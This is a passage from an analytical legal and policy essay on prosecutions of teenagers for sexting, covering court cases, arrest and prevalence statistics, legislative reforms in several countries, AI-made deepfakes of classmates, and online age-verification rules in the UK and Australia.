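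Justice Gordon McCloud's dissent relied on the victim rule. She traced it to *Gebardi*, the 1932 Mann Act case, and argued that the people a law is written to protect are exempt from prosecution under it unless the legislature says otherwise. She also thought the majority's reading produced absurd results. A child who sent an adult a picture of his own body would face up to ten years in prison, far more than an adult who sent the same kind of picture. A 12-year-old girl whom a man had groomed into photographing herself would be guilty of a felony if she sent him the picture.

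Owens answered that the victim-rule cases concerned accomplices and conspirators, while Gray "acted on his own". She accepted that an exemption might protect children whom others involve in making pornography, but said Gray had distributed a picture to someone who did not want it.

### Pictures on a boy's phone in Colorado

The boy in *T.B.* possessed pictures of other people. At 15 he met two girls, aged 17 and 15, at a Future Farmers of America conference, and each later considered herself romantically involved with him. He sent each girl a sexually explicit picture of himself, then repeatedly asked for naked pictures in return. Both resisted at first, but the older girl eventually sent three and the younger sent one. Police found the four pictures in 2013 after arresting him on unrelated sexual assault charges, of which a jury acquitted him.

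A judge found T.B. delinquent on two counts of sexual exploitation of a child for having the pictures, placed him on sex offender probation for two years and ordered him to register as a sex offender. He argued that the law covered only pictures of abuse. This argument had some support in a declaration that legislators added to the statute in 1988, which echoed *Ferber* by calling such material "a permanent record of an act or acts of sexual abuse". The Colorado Supreme Court held that the declaration explained the offence without limiting it. In Schauer's terms, the justices treated the rule as entrenched, meaning that it applied even where the reason for it might not.

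The statute required that the nudity be displayed for the sexual gratification of one of the "persons involved". Justice Márquez, for the majority, found that T.B. was involved because he had badgered the girls for the pictures. She saw no principled difference between a man who directs a child's poses in person and one who arranges the pictures by phone. Justice Gabriel, dissenting with Justice Hart, replied that T.B. had only asked for the pictures, that he had not told the girls how to pose, and that nobody had forced them to send anything.

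Gabriel was also troubled that prosecutors had charged the boy and neither of the girls, though all three had sent nude pictures of themselves. The trial judge had warned both girls before they testified that prosecutors could charge them over the picture of T.B. By 2019 Colorado had reduced such exchanges to a civil infraction with a fine of up to $50. The majority treated that change as confirming that the older law had covered teenagers, since legislators had said that a charge under the older law was usually the only one available. Márquez conceded that some people might find her decision unfair.

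### A video sent to two friends in Maryland

S.K., the girl whose case reached Maryland's highest court in 2019, had a group chat with her two best friends, a 16-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy, where they tried to outdo one another with silly pictures and videos. In October 2016 she sent them a one-minute video of herself engaged in a sex act with a male, who appears to have filmed it. No witness established his age.

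In December S.K. and the boy fell out. The other girl testified that he wrote on the board in class that S.K. was a "slut", and that he bragged S.K. would go to jail if he reported the video. He persuaded the other girl to go with him to the police officer stationed at their school. He said he was worried about S.K. and wanted her to get help. He had the video as an email attachment, and the officer took a copy and told him to delete it.

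The officer then read S.K. her rights and questioned her. She cried and was upset that the video was going around the school. She thought he had come to stop it from spreading, and he did not tell her that he suspected her of a crime. She gave him a written statement admitting that she was in the video and had sent it to her two friends. Her mother later testified that S.K. missed school for all of December and that her grades collapsed.

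Prosecutors charged S.K. with filming a minor, distributing child pornography and displaying an obscene item to a minor. The juvenile court dismissed the filming charge, because there was no evidence that she had held the camera, and found against her on the other two. The other girl testified that the boy had spread the video through the school, which he denied. Prosecutors had charged neither friend by the time of the hearing. Maryland's separate possession offence covered only images of children under 16, so keeping the video may have been lawful, but passing it on would have been the same felony S.K. was charged with.

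S.K. wore an electronic monitor for about three weeks and then remained on supervised probation. Its conditions included weekly drug tests, an anger management course, home visits and a requirement to get permission before leaving the state. The court did not order her to register as a sex offender. Because she was 16, the sex in the video was lawful. An adult who sent the same video would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $25,000 fine for a first offence.

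Six of the seven judges upheld the finding. Getty acknowledged that there might be "compelling policy reasons" for treating sexting differently and urged the legislature to consider it, but he would not write the exception himself. Hotten, the only dissenter, focused on the section's structure. It begins "A person may not" and lists forbidden acts, the first of which is causing or inducing a minor to take part in making pornography. The state conceded that the person and the minor must be different people in that item. Hotten saw no reason for "person" to mean something different three items later.

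### What the text settles, and what it leaves open

T.B. argued that Colorado's legislators had not meant their offence to apply to juveniles, but the majority there rejected the claim. A 17-year-old who sells pictures of a six-year-old is plainly a "person" who distributes them. Judges in Washington and Maryland disagreed about whether the word also covers the minor in the picture, which the statutes do not address. Owens and Getty inferred from this omission that the legislature had meant to cover that minor, while McCloud inferred that it had meant to exempt her. Both inferences assume that legislators decided a question they probably never considered.

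The legislature is better placed than a court deciding one appeal to hear evidence, set age limits and create a lesser offence. But prosecutors can charge teenagers before it acts, and T.B. had to register as a sex offender for conduct that later carried a $50 fine. The Maryland judges also applied their restraint unevenly. The obscenity law under which they upheld S.K.'s other count listed films, videotapes and computer discs but not digital files. Six judges read "film" to include a phone video, which ordinary English allows, because legislators had wanted to close technological loopholes. They relied on the legislature's purpose to widen this law but refused to use it to narrow the child pornography law, although courts usually read criminal laws strictly in the defendant's favour.

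Getty's loophole argument is sound against the reading that S.K.'s lawyers offered but weak against Hotten's main reading. The lawyers suggested that "engaged as a subject" describes only minors who cannot consent to the sex. An adult could then distribute a video of any 16-year-old who had lawfully had sex, and Getty pointed out that prosecutors would need to know the age of consent wherever a foreign video came from, with no child available to testify. Under Hotten's reading, the person and the minor must be different people. An adult who receives the picture or passes it on would still be guilty whether or not the minor agreed, and the prosecutor would have to show only that the defendant is not the child in the picture.

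*Ferber*'s argument about the lasting record that pictures leave has more force here than the dissenters allowed. S.K.'s video did spread, as Wolf had predicted such pictures would, and this hurt her badly. But that justifies punishing her only if the threat of punishment stops other teenagers from sending pictures, and none of the majority opinions offers evidence that it does. The threat may also deter teenagers from going to the police. S.K. confessed because she thought the officer was there to help. A.H. told police she was afraid of what her boyfriend might do with the photographs, and Wolf cited this in rejecting her claim to privacy. A teenager who knew of either case would have good reason not to report that her picture was circulating.

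The market reason fits the five cases poorly because nobody in them had sold a picture or tried to, although Wolf wrote that A.H.'s pictures would "undoubtedly have market value".

### Where the victim rule helps

Owens mostly reads *Gebardi* correctly in answering McCloud, since the Court exempted a woman who had merely agreed to the trip. McCloud replied that a victim escapes guilt as an accomplice only because she cannot be guilty of the offence itself, and that the government in *Gebardi* had conceded this. But the woman in that case had not transported anybody, so the concession does not settle whether a protected person who carries out the forbidden act can be guilty.

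Whether a child acted alone is a poor guide to whether she deserves protection. Owens's majority opinion would probably exempt a 12-year-old who poses while a man takes the picture. If he instead persuades her to take the picture and send it to him, she has distributed it herself, though he has manipulated her just as much. McCloud's dissent is strongest in the second situation, which the majority did not resolve.

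Gray's own case is different because he was no one's victim. He wronged a woman by sending her a picture she never asked for, and it is hard to feel that the state should have ignored it. But child pornography laws do not exist to protect adults from unwanted pictures. The telephone harassment charge addressed what he had done to her, and prosecutors dropped it.

S.K. also acted on her own, so she would be guilty under Owens's phrase if it means only that the defendant had no accomplice. If Owens's reasoning depends on the unwilling recipient, it does not apply to a girl who sent a video to close friends as part of a game they all played. The victim rule fits S.K. better than any of the other teenagers whom courts found guilty, but it would not have cleared her of everything. Under the obscenity count, the minors in need of protection were her two friends, including the boy who went to the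 police. And if the male in the video was under 18, she had distributed his picture too.

An exemption for one's own image would have left A.H. and her boyfriend each liable for the other's, because the photographs showed both of them. Williams had noticed the same problem when two people under 16 have sex. The rule would not help T.B., since the pictures on his phone were of other people. McCloud herself said that a minor who exploits another minor remains liable.

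The law's purpose is therefore the better argument for most of these teenagers. A court that asked whether anyone had exploited a child would have cleared A.H. and S.K. without working out whose body was in which frame. But it would have had to judge each relationship, which is slower and less predictable than checking an age and an image. This can be hard, as in T.B.'s case, where the majority saw a boy who pressed two reluctant girls until they gave in, while two justices saw teenagers doing something foolish together.

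Where the law's text covers everyone in an exchange, prosecutors decide whom to charge. Gray argued that this invited arbitrary enforcement. Owens answered that prosecutors have wide discretion and that Gray had not shown they acted from an improper motive. In Tunkhannock, most of the students the district attorney threatened to charge were girls. In Colorado, prosecutors charged only the boy. In Maryland, at the time of the hearing, they had charged only the girl who had made herself the subject of the video.

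## How often teenagers are charged, and how the laws were rewritten

Five appeals cannot show how often police and prosecutors act against teenagers who send sexual pictures. The fullest American count covers 2008 and 2009. For *How often are teens arrested for sexting?*, Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2012) sent questionnaires to 2,712 police agencies, then telephoned investigators about 675 cases, all involving pictures that the investigators considered child pornography under the law that applied. The researchers estimated that American police handled 3,477 such cases in the two years.

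| Type of case | Share of cases | Share of these with an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| An adult took part | 36% | 62% |
| Only minors, at least one of whom acted maliciously, abusively or without consent | 31% | 36% |
| Only minors, and nothing worse than making or sending a picture ("experimental") | about 33% | 18% |

In the cases involving an adult, the adult may have been the one arrested. The experimental cases are most like A.H.'s and S.K.'s. By these figures there were about 1,150, and police made an arrest in roughly 200. According to Medical Xpress (2011), teenagers had to register as sex offenders in only a few unusual cases, and those teenagers had generally committed other serious offences such as sexual assault. T.B. does not fit that pattern, since a jury acquitted him of sexual assault and he still had to register.

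Wolak concluded that most police were handling the cases thoughtfully, and the Washington Post reported the study as good news. *Sexting by Minors Is Much Less Common Than You Think*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, questioned that reading. Both views have some merit. Arrest was unusual where no adult was involved, but police still arrested someone in almost a fifth of the cases where they had found nothing wrong beyond the picture itself. An arrest is also not the same as a charge. The Tunkhannock district attorney threatened more than a dozen students with charges by letter, without arresting them.

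### How many teenagers send pictures

The risk to any one teenager depends on how many send pictures. For a companion survey, *Prevalence and Characteristics of Youth Sexting*, Mitchell, Finkelhor and colleagues (2012) interviewed 1,560 internet users aged 10 to 17 by telephone. In the previous year, 2.5% had made or appeared in a nude or nearly nude picture, and 1% had made or appeared in one showing breasts, genitals or buttocks, which might count as child pornography. The rest described pictures of such things as underwear, swimwear or poses with clothes on. A larger share, 5.9%, had received explicit pictures.

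The United States had roughly 33 million people of those ages, so even 1% of them would be about 330,000 in a year, compared with some 1,700 police cases. The survey probably missed some teenagers, because nearly all the interviews took place on home telephones with a parent's permission. A teenager who made such a picture was therefore very unlikely to face a police investigation.

Later surveys give much higher figures, partly because researchers define sexting differently. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate that 15% to 19% of young people send sexual images. In the Norwegian study *Development and Characteristics of Sexting from Age 14 to 18 Years*, under 8% had sent a sext at 14 and 39% had done so by 18. In the German sample in *Active, Passive, and Non-Sexting Adolescents*, half had sent an explicit image, though the researchers collected the data during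 the Covid-19 pandemic.

Some of the same researchers who found arrests to be uncommon also produced the strongest evidence for discouraging sexting by minors. For *How Risky is Online Sexting by Minors?* (2024), Finkelhor, Sutton and colleagues surveyed 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28, of whom 23% had sent sexual pictures or videos of themselves before they turned 18. Of those, 37% had also suffered image abuse as minors, compared with 2.8% of the other respondents. The figure was still 35% among those who had sent pictures only occasionally, and differences in the respondents' backgrounds did not explain the gap.

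Part of that gap follows from the definitions. The researchers counted cases as image abuse if someone strongly pressured a teenager to send a picture, or if a teenager willingly sent one to a person at least five years older. Many respondents in those situations would also count as having sexted. But the gap remains on a narrower question. About 11% of those who had sexted reported that another young person had shared a picture of them without permission, compared with 0.6% of those who had not.

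The pictures can also reach people who collect abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and has them taken down, examined 512,980 abuse images and videos in 2025. The child appeared to be alone in 27% of them, according to the IWF's *‘Self-generated’ imagery*. These include images of children whom an adult had groomed or tricked, so the figure does not show how many began as messages between teenagers.

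The surveys support Judge Wolf's prediction that private pictures would get out. But neither the surveys nor the court opinions offer evidence that the threat of prosecution makes teenagers send fewer of them.

### Children as suspects in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales count suspects instead of arrests, and their figures are much more recent. In 2024, they recorded 16,330 children aged 10 to 17 as perpetrators of indecent-image offences, which are meant to protect children, according to the *2024 National Analysis of Police-Recorded CSAE crimes report* (2025) by VKPP, a national police research programme. Children made up 64% of the perpetrators whose age police knew. A third of records give no age, and including them lowers the share to about 43%. The true share is probably between the two, since many of the perpetrators of unknown age will be adults whom police never traced.

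It is unknown how many of them the offence wrongly catches. The total includes willing exchanges, pictures passed round a school to humiliate somebody, and blackmail. The figures suggest that many of the girls made the pictures themselves. Girls were 14% of the child perpetrators in contact offences such as sexual assault, but 43% in non-contact offences, most of which involve images. The VKPP analysts thought it highly likely that self-made images explained the difference. Seven years earlier, the National Police Chiefs’ Council (2017) had reported that boys and girls were equally likely to be suspects in sexting cases, but that girls were more likely to be victims.

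Children's share of known perpetrators fell from 71% in 2023 to 64%, but we can infer little from this about what children did. The number of child perpetrators rose slightly, while police identified 48% more adults. In 2024 police also stopped recording some children as suspects, a change described below.

### What juvenile records hide

Neither country's figures show what happened to most of these children. Courts usually keep juvenile files closed and often erase them early, so that a mistake at 15 does not harm a person's job prospects later. In Colorado, a judge must order the destruction or sealing of every record of a sexting case, including police records, within 42 days after the young person finishes the sentence or programme. A researcher trying to count the cases a year later would find few records.

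This secrecy also means that the public mostly hears about teenagers who appeal, as A.H. and S.K. did, or whose parents sue, as in Tunkhannock. Few people learn of a girl who admits the offence and accepts probation, or one whom a prosecutor quietly lets go. The published cases could therefore make the law seem harsher or milder than it usually is.

Threats to bring charges are even harder to count. The Weld District Attorney's Office, in northern Colorado, called the old felony charge "the thermonuclear option" and said that it and many other prosecutors in the state had rarely used it against juveniles. But a prosecutor can get an admission to a lesser offense just by mentioning the felony charge, and a count of felony cases would not include that threat.

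### Lesser offences, exemptions and classes

The Cyberbullying Research Center lists 27 US states with a law on sexual pictures that minors send or receive. Eighteen states allow a misdemeanour charge, and seven allow a felony charge. Thirteen offer diversion, in which the young person completes a class or other programme and avoids a court case. In *The Status of Sexting Laws Across the United States*, the centre counted 23 states that still had no specific law in July 2022. Prosecutors there had to use the general child pornography law or whatever other charge they could make fit.

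In West Virginia, a prosecutor or court may send a minor to an educational programme before anyone files a case, under the state code's *Sexting educational diversion program; requirements*. The programme resembles the course that District Attorney Skumanick offered in Tunkhannock, except that legislators set the requirements instead of one prosecutor. Under the statute, officials "may" offer the programme but don't have to.

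Diversion programmes also tend to assume that the young person did something wrong. *Think Before You Send*, a guide that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office wrote for young people in its diversion programme, says that people sometimes do wrong because they felt pressured. The staff offer to help anyone who is still under pressure, which is much kinder than making a girl write a report on her victim. But a girl who sent a picture because a boy bullied her is still in a programme for people who have done wrong.

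New Mexico chose a simpler approach in 2016 and exempted teenagers who willingly share pictures with each other. The Cyberbullying Research Center lists no diversion, misdemeanour or felony for them. The exemption is the nearest American equivalent to the English judges' decision in *Tyrrell*.

In 2019, two years after Washington's supreme court upheld Eric Gray's conviction, the state's legislators created separate offences for minors who deal in sexual pictures of *another* minor, with responses ranging from diversion to misdemeanour and felony charges. The word "another" settles whether minors can be prosecuted under these offences for sharing pictures of themselves, the question that had divided judges in Washington and Maryland.

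### Colorado's three levels

Colorado's first attempt at reform, a 2016 bill, failed. Opponents said it would have covered consensual exchanges and could have punished victims, according to Voice Media Group, publisher of the Denver weekly Westword. A coalition against sexual assault then worked with defence lawyers and civil liberties campaigners on a replacement, which legislators passed in 2017. Until then, the felony charge had produced "harsh and inequitable results", according to the Colorado Department of Public Safety's guide *Juvenile Sexting Prevention* (2018).

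The new section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Posting, possession, or exchange of a private image by a juvenile*, separates three kinds of conduct:

- A juvenile who distributes someone else's picture without permission commits a misdemeanour. So does one who sends a picture of himself to a person who did not ask for it and suffers emotional distress. The misdemeanour is more serious if he meant to threaten or distress the person shown.
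- A juvenile who keeps another's picture without that person's permission commits a petty offence, unless he deletes it or reports it to police within 72 hours of seeing it.
- Two juveniles who willingly exchange pictures of themselves commit a civil infraction. A court can order a class or a fine of up to $50, but it cannot issue an arrest warrant or impose detention.

A juvenile who was threatened or coerced has a defence to all three. The other person must be at least 14 or less than four years younger than the juvenile.

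These categories match the harm far better than the old felony did. Gray, who sent his picture to a woman who did not want it, would have committed a misdemeanour that covers exactly that act. The categories work less well for exchanged pictures, because an exchange counts as a civil infraction, the mildest category, only if each picture shows only its sender. The pictures in A.H.'s and S.K.'s cases each showed two people, so neither case would qualify.

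### Louisiana's transfer of cases

Louisiana already had a sexting offence for people under 17, but the same act also broke the state's law on child sexual abuse material (called child pornography in older statutes). Nothing required prosecutors to choose the lesser charge.

Legislators removed much of that choice in 2026 with Act 600, which took effect on 1 August. Under Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 134* (2026), the sexting provisions "shall govern" when a person under 17 sends an indecent picture of himself, or receives or keeps one that the person shown had sent. They do not govern when someone acts to gain money or some advantage, or to harass or distress someone, so a boy who collects pictures to blackmail girls still faces the heavier charge.

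The exception makes the reform safer for victims but leaves room for argument, because "privilege or advantage" could cover much teenage behaviour. The reform clearly doesn't protect a 17-year-old who has a picture from his 16-year-old girlfriend, or a pupil who receives a picture from someone other than the person in it. The Act mentions sending, receiving and possessing but not producing, so on a literal reading a 15-year-old who photographs herself and doesn't send the picture is worse off than one who does.

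### Recording a crime without prosecuting it

In England and Wales, a child who takes an indecent picture of herself commits an offence, and police must record every reported case as a crime. Since 2016 they have been able to close such a case under outcome 21, a code meaning that a crime happened but formal action would not be in the public interest. According to the College of Policing's *Responding to the taking or sharing of nude and semi-nude images* (2016), officers may use it when there is no sign of exploitation, grooming, profit, malice or persistent behaviour.

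The child then has no conviction or caution, but the record remains. If she later applies for a job that requires the most thorough background check, a chief officer decides whether to disclose the record. The official template letter to families calls disclosure "unlikely" unless later investigations suggest a pattern.

Police chiefs went further in 2024. Their guidance tells officers to stop recording children in willing exchanges as suspects and instead record each as a "person involved", according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *NPCC Recording of Child Self-Generated Indecent Imagery Guidance* (2024). Officers must still record two crimes for such an exchange, one of sexual activity involving a child and one of obscene publication. Forces share the data to spot children who repeatedly come to their attention.

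Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards helps explain this arrangement. Parliament left the rule unchanged, and police apply a standard when they enforce it. They can look into a picture that seems voluntary and may discover that a man obtained it by threats. Such discoveries would be less likely under an outright exemption. But the arrangement leaves children dependent on police goodwill. The chiefs circulated their guidance internally instead of publishing it, so a frightened 14-year-old can look up the law that makes her a criminal but not how officers will treat her.

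### How a milder offence can catch more children

A lighter penalty helps teenagers whom prosecutors would have charged anyway, but it can also lead prosecutors to charge teenagers they would otherwise have left alone. Prosecutors in Weld County rarely charged the old felony and complained that this left them with no reasonable consequence to impose, and the new law gave them one. It is hard to know how often they have used it since, because Colorado erases the records.

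The same worry arose in Rhode Island in 2025, when a senator proposed extending the state's lesser offence for minors who send pictures of themselves to minors who ask for or possess such pictures. The ACLU of Rhode Island, in *"Sexting" Prohibition Expansion (S 955)* (2025), supported the aim of sparing teenagers from child pornography charges but objected that the bill would expose "literally thousands more young people" to the family courts. The bill died in committee.

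The 2010 survey lends some support to the number. Nearly six times as many young people had received an explicit picture as had made or appeared in one, and some had deleted it at once. But the objection does not address a fault in the existing Rhode Island offence, which covers the sender but not a boy who pestered a girl for the picture. Girls made up 61% of the young people in the survey who had made or appeared in pictures. Extending the offence would share the blame more fairly but bring more children to court. New Mexico's exemption avoids both the unfair blame and the extra court cases when the exchange is willing.

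### Germany's one-year minimum

A German law that took effect on 1 July 2021 raised the sentences for all offenders under section 184b of the criminal code, which covers sexual images of children under 14. Legislators reversed part of the change within three years.

| Offence | Before July 2021 | From 1 July 2021 | From 28 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing | 3 months to 5 years | 1 to 10 years | 6 months to 10 years |
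| Acquiring or possessing | A fine, or up to 3 years | 1 to 5 years | 3 months to 5 years |

The one-year minimum lengthened sentences and also took away prosecutors' power to drop minor cases that did not belong under the rule. German law classes an offence with a minimum sentence of a year or more as a *Verbrechen*, a serious crime. Prosecutors may not drop such a case because the suspect's guilt is slight, even on conditions such as a payment, and they may not settle it by a written penalty order without a trial.

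Some of the people caught had been trying to protect children. The Bundesministerium der Justiz reported in its draft amendment, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen des § 184b*, that the problem had arisen especially often with parents and teachers. They had found an image on a young person's phone and forwarded it to other parents, teachers or the head of the school to warn them. Other people had noticed an abuse image in place of an acquaintance's profile picture and sent the acquaintance a screenshot to explain that someone had hacked the account. Forwarding an image as a warning was itself a crime in Germany, whereas Colorado's 72-hour rule protects a teenager who reports a picture promptly.

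In one case, a young woman's phone had automatically downloaded severe abuse material, and she carelessly failed to delete it. The local court in Buchen was convinced that she found the material repellent. It asked the Federal Constitutional Court to rule that a mandatory one-year sentence for someone like her violated the principle that punishment must match guilt.

Teenagers were also a large share of the suspects. The ministry attributed their behaviour to naivety, curiosity, a taste for adventure or a wish to impress. German juvenile courts have their own range of sentences, so the main problem for teenagers was the classification of the offence as a serious crime. An association of juvenile court professionals warned that this classification had far-reaching consequences for the many cases against young people.

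The national federation for child and youth protection, the Bundesarbeitsgemeinschaft Kinder- und Jugendschutz, had broadly welcomed the increase in 2021 as a signal against abuse. But in its evidence to parliament, *Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (2024), it argued that the law was criminalising minors, including some who willingly exchanged pictures of themselves. Because section 184b concerns children under 14, that complaint applies mostly to couples in which one partner is under 14 and the other is not. A separate section covers pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds, and the federation asked legislators to review it as well.

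Nobody disputed that the law needed repair, but the parties disagreed about how to repair it. A clause for "less serious cases" would have allowed shorter sentences, but such clauses don't affect how German law classifies an offence, so prosecutors would still have been unable to drop a case. The conservative CDU/CSU wanted to write specific exceptions and keep the one-year minimum sentence for everyone else. According to the legal affairs committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (Bundestag, 2024), its members argued that the public regards these offences as serious crimes, and that a general cut would also apply to people who make and trade huge quantities of the worst videos. They feared lower sentences in those cases and weaker powers of investigation.

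The governing parties replied that no list of exceptions could be complete because the situations varied too much and changed too fast. They lowered the minimum sentences for everyone, kept the higher maximums and trusted prosecutors to tell the cases apart. The CDU/CSU's worry about weaker sentences for serious offenders was legitimate, though judges could still impose up to ten years for distribution. The government also expected the change to help abused children, since police who spend less time on worried parents can prioritize cases of ongoing abuse.

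The episode partly supports Hirschman's belief that officials will notice a perverse effect and correct it. Judges and prosecutors saw the effect in their own cases, and state justice ministers asked for a review in June 2022. Yet the judges' association had warned of nearly all these problems in September 2020, before parliament passed the law, and people caught under it had to wait for a correction that came almost four years after that warning.

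### Sexual pictures of classmates made with AI

In October 2024, a 13-year-old boy in Wisconsin took a photograph of a classmate celebrating her bat mitzvah, used AI to turn it into a nude picture and shared it on Snapchat. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 15% of students knew of an explicit AI image of a classmate, and students reported that these images were much more likely to show girls. The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other, and laws aren’t keeping up* describes both the case and the survey.

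British children have also reported more such pictures. They can use the Report Remove service to ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves, with support from the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Those figures include images faked without AI and do not show how many of the people responsible were other pupils.

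The victim rule does not help the boy in Wisconsin, because he is not the person the law protects. The girl sent no picture and took no risk. Any case for leniency has to rest on his age and on the likelihood that a 13-year-old does not grasp how much he has hurt her. These are also the reasons for treating young thieves and bullies less severely than adults.

Reforms written for willing exchanges rightly do not cover a boy who makes a fake nude of someone else. Louisiana's Act 600 applies only to pictures of oneself or pictures sent by the person shown, so he would face the full law on child sexual abuse material. The Markup reported that in Louisiana this meant at least five years in prison for AI-made images, whatever the offender's age.

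A penalty that severe can also fail the girl. Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, a Massachusetts organisation that works against child sexual abuse, expects most prosecutors not to bring a case if the only punishment available was designed for adults. The boy then learns nothing, and the girl sees that nobody acted. Several states have tried to create a middle option. In South Carolina, minors with no related record go to the family court, where the law recommends counselling. In Florida, using intimate images to harass someone is a misdemeanour for a first offender and a felony for a repeat offender or anyone who profits. Massachusetts directs adolescents to an education programme.

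Little is known about the punishments young offenders have received, so nobody can yet compare these approaches. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, supports criminal penalties for sharing intimate images without consent. In a 2017 survey by her group, people who had done this named jail as one of the strongest deterrents. Franks does not extend that argument to ordinary sexting, and said that shaming and scaring children about it can discourage them from asking an adult for help when someone is exploiting them.

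## Age limits online, from children's privacy law to chatbots

Legislators have also tried to keep children off risky services, usually by setting a minimum age. The most familiar limit, 13 for social media, comes from the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The law covers sites aimed at children and general sites that know a particular user is under 13. It doesn't ban children from using any service, but getting consent in a form that regulators accept is slow and costly, so Facebook and many other companies asked new users for a date of birth and turned away anyone under 13.

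### Parents who helped their children lie

*Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55% said their child had a Facebook account. A summary by Stanford CIS (2011), a law school research centre, gives the figure for 11-year-olds as 32%.

Among parents whose 12-year-old had a Facebook account, 82% had known when the child signed up and 76% had helped. Of all the parents surveyed, 36% knew that their child had joined before turning 13, and 68% of those had helped create the account. About a quarter of the parents surveyed had therefore helped a child break Facebook's age rule.

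Congress meant to give parents control over what companies learned about their children. But Facebook did not admit 11-year-olds even with a parent's consent, so a parent who was happy for an 11-year-old to join could allow it only if the account used a false date of birth.

A child who lies about her age to open an account loses protections, including those of COPPA itself. A company that believes she is 13 has no duty to tell her parents what data it collects or to let them delete it. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will also be listed as 18 when she is 15, and will then lose whatever limits the service puts on minors' accounts, such as restrictions on messages from strangers or on sexual material. If she claims to be 18 at the start, she never has those limits.

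The researchers concluded that lying about age had become normal and that this created "safety and privacy issues", in a passage quoted by NetFamilyNews. Their survey supports the claim about lying better than the one about safety, since they asked parents about sign-ups and did not follow what happened to the children afterwards. The limit may also have kept away some of the 45% of 12-year-olds without an account, but the survey provides little evidence on this. Still, its findings make it hard to defend a limit that depends on a typed birthday, and later laws have mostly required stronger checks.

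### Age checks in the UK

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required social media and similar services that allow pornography, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep it from under-18s. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, accepts methods such as estimating age from a photograph of the user's face, matching the face to an identity document, or checking a credit card. It does not accept a birthday that the user types in.

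Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) records over 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026 the ten most popular pornography sites in the UK all checked ages, as did 64 of the top 100. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 were open to anyone.

Researchers tracked the phones, tablets and computers of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so many children probably left when asked for proof of age.

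The other half visited sites without checks. Five children had visited pornography sites in both the earlier and later rounds of tracking. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. A 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the first round went to 25 different sites in the second. Five children are too few to draw conclusions from, but web traffic figures suggest a similar shift. Ten of 17 sites without checks that Ofcom followed gained visitors, and one grew from about 10,000 visitors a day to 25,000.

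Age checks could leave the most determined children worse off by displacing them to sites that ignore the rules. A group of legal academics warned Ofcom in evidence that such sites may also carry pirated or illegal material. The checks may therefore protect children who would have come across pornography by accident, but send those who search for it to more harmful sites. Nobody has counted both groups well enough to compare the harm.

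Another workaround is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The number of daily VPN users in the UK rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million after the checks began. Ofcom could not tell how many of the new users were children. Only 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had recently used a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

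The Act aims to reduce the harm children meet online, but their exposure to harmful content has stayed about the same. In spring 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks, and in late 2025, after the checks began, 73% did, though the share who had seen something that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%. In October 2026 Ofcom reported no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content over the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

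### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia set a higher limit for a wider range of services. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A platform that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty, so the law avoids the problem of the child pornography statutes, under which a teenager could be both victim and offender.

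Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), a release from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

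Those totals do not show how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, about social media shortly before the limit and about three months after it.

| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Before the limit | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
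| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child had used Pinterest, then unrestricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Child agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent did not know that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children rarely needed to deceive a platform to keep an account. When asked why they still had one, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had wrongly judged them old enough. Some had lied, with 37.1% listing their age as 16 or over, much as American parents had lied about their children's ages on Facebook in 2011. Many children also used platforms without their own account, perhaps by browsing without logging in or by using a parent's or sibling's account. A child on a parent's account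 would get an adult's settings and recommendations.

The rise in parents who did not know about their children's use is the clearest sign of harm to children, because a parent who doesn't know can't help when something goes wrong. In 2011, most parents of 12-year-olds on Facebook knew their children were on it. The rise appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. These children may have hidden their use, or their parents may have assumed that the law had ended it.

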